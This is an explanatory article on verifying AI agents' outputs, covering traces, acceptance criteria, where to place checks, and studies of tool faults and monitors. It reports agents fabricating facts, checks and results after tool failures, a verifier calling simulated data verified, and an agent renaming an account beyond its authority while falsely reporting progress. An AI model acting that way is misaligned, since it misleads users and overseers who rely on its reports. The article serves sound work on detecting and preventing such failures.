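# Verifying AI agents' work and tracing each artifact to the run that produced it

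## Agent runs, traces and artifacts

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through ordinary software. The model outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a program, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then selects the next action. Agents write code, fill in tables and draft reports this way, sometimes over hundreds of steps that nobody watches. The person who receives the result has to check whether it is correct and, often, which run of the agent produced it. Engineers do the same for conventional programs, and much of their established vocabulary also applies to agents. Agents make these checks harder because they can take different steps each time they get the same task, and because the accounts they write of their own work may be false.

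### One run, from request to delivery

A *pipeline* is the sequence of steps by which one or more agents and programs turn a task into an *artifact*, which is anything that someone can store and pass on, such as a file, a code commit, a report or an answer. A *run* is one execution of the pipeline on one task, from the request to delivery or failure. Coding tools use the word *session* for one continuous conversation between a user and an agent, and a run may span several sessions.

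In an invented example, a purchasing department keeps 240 supplier contracts as files numbered 001 to 240. Its manager asks an agent for a short summary report and a table of each contract's payment term, the number of days the company has to pay an invoice.

The request goes first to the *harness*, the ordinary software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the permissions in force, and finally the user's message. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command that prints the file README.md. The harness, rather than the model, runs the command, then appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This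 repeats until the model returns a message for the user.

In the contract run, the lead agent first lists the folder and writes a plan. Codex has a tool for plans. The lead agent in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* saves its plan to a separate memory so that the plan isn't lost when the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The contract run's lead agent then starts three *subagents*, agents that each do part of the task and report back, and assigns them files 001–080, 081–160 and 161–240.

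In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation, and the parent passes it only one text prompt, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. The subagent sends back only its final message, not its tool calls or their results. So the subagent can't account for any of the manager's wishes that the lead agent leaves out of the prompt, and the lead agent never sees any page of the contracts. When the lead agent in Anthropic's research system gave short, vague instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

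Each subagent in the example writes its rows to an intermediate file (`terms_a.csv`, `terms_b.csv` or `terms_c.csv`) and passes back only a reference to it. Anthropic recommends this arrangement because content degrades when one agent retells what another found. The lead agent merges the three files into `payment_terms.csv`, counts the terms and writes `summary.docx`. Those two files are the final artifacts.

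The run ends with a *work report*, the agent's own account of what it did and found. Here the agent states that it read all 240 contracts, that 150 set a term of 30 days, 62 a term of 60 days and 28 some other term, and that it checked 20 rows against the source files. The report is separate from the work itself, though the two are easy to confuse. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changed on disk, while the closing message mostly signals that the loop has ended. In a plainer example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

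### The harness and the trace

In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is kept, when validation runs, how the system recovers from failures and when execution may stop.

A model only produces text, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Their data show why the harness matters. They scanned a public collection of failed runs, 58 of them by a multi-agent system called Magentic-One. In 25 of these, the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the experiment script had then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the collection blamed an agent other than the lead agent in 21 of the 25.

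*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists several possible components of a harness, including a verifier that checks whether the agent accomplished the task and a record that someone can audit afterwards. Not every harness includes every component, so anyone who takes over an existing pipeline should check for both before relying on either.

The *trace*, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the stored record of a run's messages, tool calls, tool results and file changes, in order. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes in the trace the instructions, the documents the agent retrieved, its memory operations, the messages between agents and the final response. Codex records a tool call as one entry, with the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier, and records the tool's output as another entry with the same identifier. In the contract run, such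 a pair would show that a subagent opened file 117 and what text came back.

Traces have gaps, and three of them matter in practice:

- **Reasoning.** A Codex reasoning entry holds a short readable summary and an encrypted remainder, so an auditor may not see the full reasoning behind a step.
- **Long runs.** Models can take in only so much text at once. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) therefore checks after each tool result whether the conversation has outgrown a threshold for compaction. Codex compacts by replacing the conversation with a shorter list of items. A pipeline that saves only the model's latest input loses the steps that came before.
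- **Subagents.** Anthropic's toolkit stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file. The contract run would leave at least four transcripts, and an archive with only the lead agent's conversation would contain no record of anyone opening a contract. Messages from inside a subagent carry a field, `parent_tool_use_id`, that helps a program join the pieces.

### Three questions about one report

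Suppose the manager has `summary.docx` open. She can ask whether it is correct, whether the agent did the work it says it did, and which run produced this exact version of the file. Answering one does not answer the others.

Suppose the third subagent opened only 50 of its 80 files, noticed that all 50 set a term of 30 days, and entered 30 days for the rest. The guess happens to be right every time. The report is correct, and the department knows which run produced it, but the agent read only 210 of the 240 contracts.

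Suppose instead that the subagents read every file. Contract 117 sets a term of 30 days on page 2, and an amendment on the last page raises it to 60. The second subagent reads both pages but records 30. The agent did the reading it reported, but its report is wrong. The correct counts are 149 contracts at 30 days and 63 at 60 days, and even a perfect record tying the output file to Monday's run would not fix the error.

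In a third version, the content and the work are both sound, but the department ran the pipeline on Monday and again on Thursday. Each run saved a `summary.docx` with the same figures in slightly different words, and a colleague later fixed a typo in one copy. Nobody can tell which run the manager's copy came from, or whether any run produced it in this form, unless someone recorded the file's digest (a short fingerprint computed from its bytes) when each run ended.

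In one real run that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the final answer was correct and the only failure was in the procedure. The questions also require different evidence. The manager needs the artifact and the contracts to judge correctness, the trace to judge the work, and a provenance record to identify the run. The provenance record lists the inputs, steps and agents that produced the file.

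### Verification against stated conditions

Whether the summary is correct depends on the conditions it had to satisfy. In software engineering, *verification* means checking a product against stated conditions. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of a systems engineering handbook, collects the standard definitions. One defines verification as providing objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements. Another, from the engineering body IEEE, defines it as evaluating whether the products of a development phase satisfy the conditions that applied at the start of that phase. The timing matters for agents too. *Acceptance criteria* are conditions that someone writes down before anyone judges the work. For the contract table, they might require one row per file number, each showing the term now in force after any amendments.

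An artifact can meet every condition and still be unsatisfactory because the conditions were wrong. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call this a specification fault and reserve the word *validation* for checking the specification itself. A good result can also fail the conditions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result.

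In Anthropic's research system, a language model rates a report's general quality from 0.0 to 1.0, using a rubric that covers factual accuracy, citations, completeness, sources and tool use. It also gives a pass-fail grade. Such a score is useful for comparing two versions of an agent, but if the contract summary scores 0.9, the manager still doesn't know whether the row for contract 117 is right. If the score is a weighted sum, good prose can also make up for a wrong number.

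Whether a check counts as verification depends on the question, not on who answers it. A language model that gets contract 117 and its row and has to decide whether the two agree is doing verification, even if it does so badly. Anthropic found its judge especially effective when a test had a clear answer and the judge only had to check for it.

### Faults, errors and failures

When a check finds a problem, it helps to know whether it is a failure, an error or a fault, which everyday speech mixes up. Avižienis and colleagues define a *failure* as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues use the same scheme for agents.

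In the version of the contract run where the amendment goes unnoticed, the error is the 30 in row 117. It appears first in `terms_b.csv`, then in the merged table, then in the counts. The failure occurs when the manager receives the report. The fault is harder to identify. It could be the subagent's careless reading, or the lead agent's prompt, if that asked for "the payment term" without mentioning amendments. The words "judged or supposed" in the definition allow for such disputes.

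Many errors never become failures. If a subagent records a supplier's address wrongly and nobody uses the address, no harm follows. An error that is present but undetected is a *latent* error. When a latent error passes from one component to another, each component classifies it differently. Handing over the bad row is a failure of the second subagent, and the row is an external fault for the lead agent. At this point, no failure has reached the manager. An error caught at this handoff takes one correction in one file, while the same error caught after delivery may already have set the date of a payment.

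Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a real trace that shows the chain. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The researchers place the origin in the agent's decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. The error was the agent's belief that it had asked Alex Turner. The run ended with nothing copied and the account still renamed. Renaming accounts was outside the agent's authority, so the run would have broken its specification even if the agent had gone on to deliver the server.

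### The four outcomes of a check

A *checker* is whatever judges an output: the agent itself, another model, a program or a person. Avižienis and colleagues note that a detecting mechanism can signal a failure that has not occurred (a false alarm) or miss one that has. A checker can make either mistake. It can also correctly report a failure or correctly report none, so a check has four possible outcomes.

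| | The checker flags the output | The checker passes the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is wrong** | Error caught: row 117 has 30 days, and the checker finds the amendment | Error missed: the checker stops reading at page 2 and never sees the amendment |
| **The output is correct** | False alarm: row 118 is right, but the checker takes a delivery deadline for the payment term | Correct output passed: row 118 is right, and the checker agrees |

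If a check misses an error and the manager trusts the row more because it was checked, she is worse informed than she would be with no check. After a false alarm, somebody has to reread a correct row, and an agent that responds to the flag can introduce an error by changing it.

In daily use, a pipeline shows whether the checker flagged or passed an output, but not whether the output was correct. Measuring a checker therefore requires a set of outputs independently known to be right or wrong. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags. The detection rate alone isn't enough to judge a checker, because one that flags every output has a detection rate of 100% and is useless.

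The unit of output also has to be clear. If the acceptance criteria require every row to be right, a checker can judge 239 of 240 rows correctly, miss one bad row, and pass a table it should have rejected.

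## Setting acceptance criteria and deciding where to check

Someone has to decide what counts as a correct contract table before anyone can check it. The manager asked for each contract's payment term, but she didn't say whether an amendment overrides the original clause or what to enter for a contract that sets no term. If she doesn't decide these points, the agent decides them during the run, and she may never learn what it chose.

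### Writing the criteria before the work

Plans change during a long run, and acceptance criteria that exist only in the plan change too. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe a *task contract* that a pipeline sets when it accepts a task. The contract records the intended outcome, what lies outside the task, the evidence required, the limits and the agent's authority. It stays fixed, so the acceptance criteria remain the same when the plan changes.

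Hindsight can also weaken acceptance criteria. Someone who has already looked at 240 tidy rows can easily settle for "the table has 240 rows" as a criterion. Some checkers therefore compile their criteria without seeing the candidate, a method described in the section on checking the final artifact.

Checks during the run also need criteria that exist by then. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a monitoring model only the opening part of a coding agent's run and had it judge whether the run had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The monitor flagged 18.2% of the runs past that point when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the task's core requirements. The requirements made the most difference where the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share flagged from 3% to 22%. They made little difference for failures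 caused by a broken environment (38% without them and 42% with them), since those failures show up in the agent's behavior anyway.

Acceptance criteria should come from the original request. In 13 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analyzed, the first fault occurred while the system was setting up the task. In most of these, a manager agent had given its team a garbled or substituted version of the question. A checker that took its criteria from the manager's message would have approved a good answer to the wrong question.

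The user can still change her mind about the criteria. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) asked to add, reject and change requirements while they planned a task with an agent. A pipeline can allow this if it saves each version of the criteria and records who changed it. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether the criteria changed because the user wanted something new or because the agent took a shortcut.

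### What makes a criterion checkable

A criterion is checkable if two competent checkers with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. It has to name the exact property, the evidence that settles the matter and, where this isn't obvious, what counts as a failure. A good way to test a criterion is to think of a wrong artifact that would satisfy it:

| Weak criterion | A wrong result that passes | Checkable version |
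|---|---|---|
| The table is complete | 240 rows, with file 031 twice and file 032 missing | Each number from 001 to 240 appears exactly once |
| Every row has a payment term | "30 days" in every row | The term matches the one now in force in the contract file, after any amendments |
| Every row cites its source | Row 118 cites a page about delivery deadlines | The cited page states the term in the row |
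| The summary fits the table | The counts add up to 240, but two of them are wrong | A recount of the table gives exactly the summary's figures |

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) calls a check a *proxy* if a wrong answer could also pass it, such as a check that shows only that a program ran or that a file has the right shape. The paper's instructions require the checker to list the test it ran and the result for each requirement, and to work out the expected answer from the specification rather than by the agent's method. An inconclusive test counts as a failure, and so does a requirement that the agent may have misread.

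A budget task in *Verify by Doing* (2026) shows how an evaluator can check a proxy instead of the acceptance criteria. The task required consistent totals, tax-adjusted net revenue and the correct payer for each expense. The first version of the evaluator checked labels and headers but not the numbers. A later procedure inspected the expense and revenue cells, and the researchers used them to recompute nine sums and seven net figures. This covers only the arithmetic. Checking the payers requires evidence from outside the artifact, because someone has to compare the workbook with the source records.

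Some requirements, such as "the summary should read well", are worth giving the agent even though two checkers may disagree about whether they have been met. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* suggests letting users specify both hard and soft requirements, which an automated checker could track during the run. In the contract run, a wrong term would fail a hard requirement, while a clumsy sentence would fail a soft one.

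### The arithmetic of compounding errors

Once the criteria exist, the pipeline's builder has to decide when to apply them. Checking every step seems safest, because small error rates compound quickly. Suppose a run has 20 steps, each step has an independent 97% chance of being correct, and any error spoils the result. The run's chance of success is then 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

Suppose a check now follows every step, with a detection rate of 60% and a *repair rate* of 50%, meaning that the agent fixes half of the errors correctly flagged. (Measured repair rates are in the section on choosing a checker.) Each check removes 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the errors, so the error rate per step falls from 3% to 2.1%. A single check at the end with the same rates would instead remove 30% of the failures, provided that one repair fixes the whole artifact.

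| Arrangement | Calculation | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.97²⁰ | 54% |
| A check after every step | 0.979²⁰ | 65% |
| One final check, where a repair fixes the whole artifact | 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.30 | 68% |
| One final check, where a repair fixes only one error | 0.54 + 0.34 × 0.30 | 64% |

The last row uses 0.34 because 34% of runs contain exactly one error, and a single fix can save only those. The final check's lead therefore depends entirely on how many errors one repair can fix. Even so, one check does about as well as 20.

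Step checks are therefore worthwhile where errors are easier to find or repair near their origin. They would match the 68% result if they detected 73% of errors instead of 60%. If agents repaired 80% of the errors flagged at each step, the result would rise to 73%. Errors in the contract run are plausibly easier to find early, because checking one row against contract 117 is easier than checking the finished table against 240 files.

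The calculation leaves out false alarms, which are a drawback of step checks. If each check wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, 64% of flawless 20-step runs will have at least one false alarm.

It also assumes that steps fail independently, which is often false. Wang and colleagues collect evidence that one error makes the next more likely. In one experiment they cite, researchers inserted wrong earlier outputs into a model's history, and its later accuracy fell. In another case, 90.5% of a coding agent's edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. The second comparison is weaker evidence because hard tasks cause both first and second failures. Still, if one error makes others more likely, fixing it early also helps prevent later ones.

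Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show why the speed of recovery matters in long runs. A run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, using invented rates, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive.

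*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) measured the effect of step checks, and its results are less encouraging. Without the checks, a coding agent solved 75.5% of its tasks in 46.4 steps on average. When the agent proposed three candidate actions at every step and a verifier chose among them, it solved 76.2% in 38.2 steps, at 2.16 times the total cost. With five candidates, it solved 76.0% in 35.9 steps, at 2.32 times the cost. The checks shortened the runs but barely raised the success rate, and the shorter runs didn't save enough to cover the cost of the checks.

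This arithmetic doesn't apply to steps that nobody can undo. If the contract pipeline also paid invoices, a final check could find a wrong payment but not reverse it. The check has to come before the action, even if the check is expensive. Retrying can also do harm. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation repeated the external action in 53% of trials.

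*From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026), a paper on research agents, gives a rule for the remaining steps. It calls a step *consequential* if its output changes a later step's input, determines whether an experiment goes ahead or contributes to an experimental claim. Before passing on such an output, the harness checks it against the available evidence and then checks whether it contains what the next step needs. In the contract run, the steps that wrote the three intermediate files would qualify, while listing the folder a second time would not.

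### Where errors enter in failed runs

Wang and colleagues looked for where errors began in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 88 came from a public collection, Who&When, and 7 from another, MAD. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole trace and filled in a record of 38 fields. The record identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, the evidence against it, any response and the controls that could have caught it.

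In the Who&When runs, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, typically around step 9 of a 50-step run. The failure became visible a median of 67% of the run's length later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, where an agent asserted a fact, a search result or a check that it had no basis for. Misread or dropped observations made up 11%.

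In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of them. In 60 of the 68 (88%), the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent acted on it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

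An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). The usual response was a retry or a new plan. Four responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the same false belief, and the same loop returned in another form.

That last finding shows how unsuccessful recoveries go wrong, but not how often recovery fails. The sample contains only failed runs, and the record traces a fault that led to the failure, so runs in which an agent fully repaired its error and went on to succeed could not appear.

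The record also lists every control that would have both observed the error and reached the affected state, and marks the most direct one:

| Control | Most direct control (runs) | Would have reached the error (runs) | Share of 95 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 11 | 70 | 74% |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 17 | 64 | 67% |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 17 | 41 | 43% |
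| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 14 | 38 | 40% |
| Provenance for stored facts | 20 | 36 | 38% |
| Human review | 0 | 31 | 33% |
| Rules on permitted actions, enforced during the run | 3 | 30 | 32% |
| Tests with known expected results | 8 | 20 | 21% |
| Coordination protocol between agents | 4 | 18 | 19% |
| Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data | 1 | 4 | 4% |
| Checkpoint and restore | 0 | 1 | 1% |

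Provenance ranks first in the first column because a rule against storing any claim without a source would have directly rejected most of the fabrications. Checkpoints rank last partly because a saved copy doesn't detect anything by itself. The researchers separately assessed whether restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough, and found that it would have been in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

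No one reran an agent with any of these controls in place, so the table records judgments about what would have worked. A judge that reads the decisive evidence may still ignore it, as the agents did. The annotator was also a model, and the study reports no agreement between human annotators. In the one outside comparison, 59% of the Who&When runs had a model-chosen starting point within one step of the mistake that human labelers had called decisive. The tasks were question answering and programming in closed test environments, so the study doesn't cover irreversible actions. Some of the failures involved answers emitted by the harness, a problem covered in the section on recording runs.

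The study by Zhao and colleagues has more reliable labels and more runs. It covers 1,794 coding runs by seven models in three harnesses, and 1,184 of those runs failed. A model drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each failed run and settled every label. Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. That is proportionally later than in Wang and colleagues' data, but still early in the run. The first visible sign of the error came around step 16.

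One agent in this study tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The error "not a git repository" did not appear until step 23. A one-line check of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

Such false premises, where an agent acts on an unverified assumption, caused 30.7% of the decisive errors. This favors lightweight checks on assumptions near the start of a run. General monitoring is harder. After a decisive error, the median agent had one step left to recover, and the monitor described above flagged at most 8.7% of failures while recovery was still possible.

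Zhao and colleagues also looked at successful runs, which Wang and colleagues could not. In 71% of them, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones before recovery became impossible. Part of this gap may reflect easier problems. Even so, both studies found a weakness that a pipeline can target by stopping whenever a tool returns an error and continuing only after a person or program has dealt with it. The models in the coding study date from 2025, and current ones may respond more reliably.

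### A check for every subtask

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriMAP, a system in which a planning model decides both what to check and where. The planner divides the task into subtasks and writes the checks for each one before any work on it begins. The checks are short Python programs when the requirements are exact, and instructions to a model when they concern meaning. The agent doing a subtask never sees the overall task, so the checks also give it wider context from the planner.

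A subtask passes only if it passes every check. If it fails, the agent tries again with the error message, up to three attempts by default. If they all fail, the planner writes a new plan and the work starts over. For the contract run, the planner might require that `terms_b.csv` contain each number from 081 to 160 once and that each term's cited page support it.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the weaker GPT-4o-mini for the subtasks. They compared VeriMAP with the same kind of team without checks, with a team that used one generic check per subtask ("does the output follow the instruction?"), and with GPT-4.1 working alone:

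| Benchmark | No checks | Generic check | VeriMAP | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions over news articles) | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Olympiads (competition math) | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |

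Specific checks clearly beat generic ones on the harder tasks. In one competition problem, the agents had to find a value of *x* that never solves an equation, whatever the value of *a*. They answered 2 and −2. The generic checker accepted both values because they make a denominator zero. VeriMAP's Python check substituted both into the original equation and showed that −2 always solves it. An agent then corrected the answer to 2.

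The advantage over a single strong model is much smaller. It is three of 74 tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard and 0.4 percentage points on the Olympiads set. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP scored 64.6% on MultiHopRAG, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone scored 84.4%. Splitting up a task that one model can already do well may lose more accuracy than the checks recover.

The checks also let many errors through. VeriMAP got 58.8% of the Olympiads problems wrong, and its checks passed wrong answers on 55.4% of all the problems. On BigCodeBench-Hard, they passed wrong programs in 23% of tasks and rejected correct ones in 22%. The generic check never rejected a correct program, but it passed a wrong one in every task the team failed, or 72% of all tasks.

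VeriMAP cost roughly $0.001 more per task than the single agent. In an earlier version of the paper, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), the agents doing the subtasks accounted for most of the cost, followed by the verifier and then the planner. Python checks kept the verifier's share down on programming tasks because they use few tokens. The paper reports costs in dollars but gives no token totals or running times. Running time must grow with the number of attempts, though, because VeriMAP runs its subtasks one after another. On BigCodeBench-Hard, it averaged 1.85 rounds of planning per task, compared with 1.07 for the generic check.

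### Checks at the most vulnerable steps

When a pipeline can't check every subtask, its designers need a way to rank them. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sherlock* by counterfactual analysis. They ran a workflow normally, then altered one step's instructions, removed some of its context or replaced its output with a faulty one. They reran everything after that step and measured how far the final accuracy fell. The average fall is that step's vulnerability. They repeated this on more than 100 workflows, which gave over 15,000 traces.

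Faults in the last step did the most damage, since no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the next most, because a misread instruction affects every step that follows. Later steps often corrected faults in the middle steps, of which those that combine many inputs were the most vulnerable. Sherlock's rule therefore assigns a budget of *k* checks to the last step, then the first, then the middle steps, starting with those that combine the most inputs.

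In the contract run, this puts the first check on the finished report, the second on the lead agent's division of the work, and the third on the merge of the three files. The last step ranks high here, even though the two studies of failed runs found early errors, because those studies counted where errors began, while Ro and colleagues measured how much harm an error does once it is there. A builder needs both figures, and the first step scores high on both.

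Sherlock also uses a small trained model to choose a type of check for each step, such as self-criticism, a vote or a debate between models. More expensive checks weren't always more accurate, and some lowered accuracy. Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% compared with the same workflows without checks. Its checks cost 26.0% less than those of a competing method that searches for good workflows by trial and error.

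These savings matter because checking a single output can multiply its cost by up to 53.2 and its time by up to 28.9. Sherlock saves time by starting the next steps while a check is still running. If the check changes the output substantially, the system discards the later work and goes back to that step. Compared with waiting for each check, this shortened the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark.

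Running ahead before a check finishes can waste computation. If a check changes the output in 20% of cases and three steps run in the meantime, the pipeline throws away 0.6 steps of work on average, plus any checks on those steps. For code and math, the researchers found no quick way to tell a harmless rewording from a real correction, so Sherlock discards the later work after any revision in those tasks. Running ahead is also unsuitable when the next step sends an email or pays an invoice. Ro and colleagues tested small open models, with 8 billion parameters for the main work, on fairly short tasks, so the ranking of steps may differ for a strong agent that runs for hours.

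### Checks on close votes

Some pipelines give the same question to several agents and take the majority answer. A 5 to 4 vote looks doubtful and a 9 to 0 vote looks safe, so the margin seems to show where a further check is worth the money. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) examined this idea in an exact mathematical model with nine yes-or-no votes.

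In the model, each of nine agents errs 20% of the time under ordinary conditions. In 10% of cases, all nine rely on the same bad evidence, and each errs 80% of the time. Without further checks, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases. A verifier that errs 2% of the time can decide some cases in place of the majority. If it decides the close votes (5 to 4 and 6 to 3), it handles 26% of cases and the overall error rate falls to 7.93%. If it decides the same number of randomly chosen cases instead, the overall error rate is 9.06%.

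If the bad evidence misleads each agent 90% of the time, checking close votes becomes worse than checking at random, leaving an error of 9.98% instead of 9.41%. Shared bad evidence now tends to produce large majorities for the wrong answer, and 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. The best policy is now to check unanimous votes first, which lowers the error to 6.73%.

Checking works only if the verifier has its own evidence. If the bad evidence always misleads the verifier too, checking every case gives an error of 11.80%, slightly worse than not checking. In the contract run, nine agents that all received a scan without the last page would agree on 30 days for contract 117, and so would a verifier with the same scan.

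The pipeline generates nine answers to every question and then runs a verifier in about a quarter of cases. The model includes the number of checks and of messages that carry the votes, but it has no figures for tokens or time. It also assumes that agents are equally good and that, apart from the shared evidence, they err independently. Before using vote margins to decide where to check, a team would have to measure how often the majority and the verifier are wrong at each margin, using a sample of its own cases with known answers, including cases where the vote was unanimous.

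## Checking tool results and handoffs during the run

After deciding where to check, builders need to decide exactly what each check will test. They usually start with the form of a result, because that is easiest to check, and then add checks on its values, on the state of files and databases after a write, and on what one agent passes to the next. Ordinary programs can do most of these checks without calling a model.

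### Form

A form check tests whether a result has the structure the next step expects. For `terms_b.csv`, a short program can require every row to have a file number, a term in days and a page number, all as whole numbers. This catches a row with no page number, or one that gives the term as "net thirty". *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) reports that parsing problems, such as malformed JSON (a text format for structured data) or missing fields, were the most frequent cause of task failures in production agent systems, accounting for nearly 38% of the failures observed.

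The same check accepts the incorrect value of 30 in row 117 because 30 is a whole number. It also accepts a tool call with a wrong but well-formed argument. If the second subagent needs file 117 but requests file 171, it gets a real contract and payment term, with no error message.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how much one such argument raises the rate of wrong outcomes. The agents used simulated tools such as a weather service and a calendar. After the model wrote its first tool call, the test software changed one argument before executing it, for instance from London to Manchester. The study paired each altered run with an unaltered run of the same model on the same task. Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the outcome was wrong in 52.4% of unaltered runs and 74.5% of altered runs. The rate for unaltered runs is so high partly because the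 test software never showed the models the tools' parameter formats, and many calls failed for that reason alone. In the 376 pairs where all of the altered run's calls executed without errors, the rates were 26.3% for unaltered runs and 71.0% for altered runs.

In 157 of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. The models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, and newer models may notice the mistake more often. A program can compare the executed argument with the task, so a builder doesn't have to rely on the model to notice. In the contract run, the harness can reject any row for file 117 that is based on a call that opened file 171.

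### Values

A value check compares a result with something already known, such as a permitted range, a total or earlier data. The contract pipeline can reject a term of 3,000 days, counts that don't add up to 240, or a term that differs from last year's table without a cited amendment. None of these rules catches the error in row 117, because 30 days is within the range, the counts still add up, and last year's table may well list 30 too if it predates the amendment.

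Agents read every tool result, so they could also check the values. Researchers have tested how well agents do this by deliberately breaking tools or corrupting their results, a method called *fault injection*.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout, while others returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded, so part of the 58.8% may be unrelated to the fault.

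Across all faults, models that reason at length before acting noticed problems at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than ordinary models from the same families. An added instruction to check every tool result made no measurable difference for the two models that received it. Kraishan counted only what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counts as having missed it.

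Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, looked at the final answers instead. Four agents worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases and shell commands while a program injected nine types of fault. Of 2,100 runs, 45.6% ended with a correct answer, 17.3% with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, and 37.1% with an honest report of failure or no result at all. The type of fault explained more of the fabrication than the choice of model did:

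| Fault | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run with partial data, the agent received half of the rows it needed, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, which the researchers call *silent ingestion*. DeepSeek-V4, the best of the four agents, gave wrong answers in 5.5% of all its runs, but in 27.2% of those with partial data.

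Agents handle a bad result better when its defect is visible. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that could not answer the user's question. When the result had the status "error", the model never invented a value or gave a false excuse. When the status was "ok" but "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, 45.3% of responses did one or the other. Truncated results led to such dishonesty in 3.5% of cases, far less often than partial data did in the previous study. This is probably because Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the requested value, which left an obvious gap, while a partial table can look complete.

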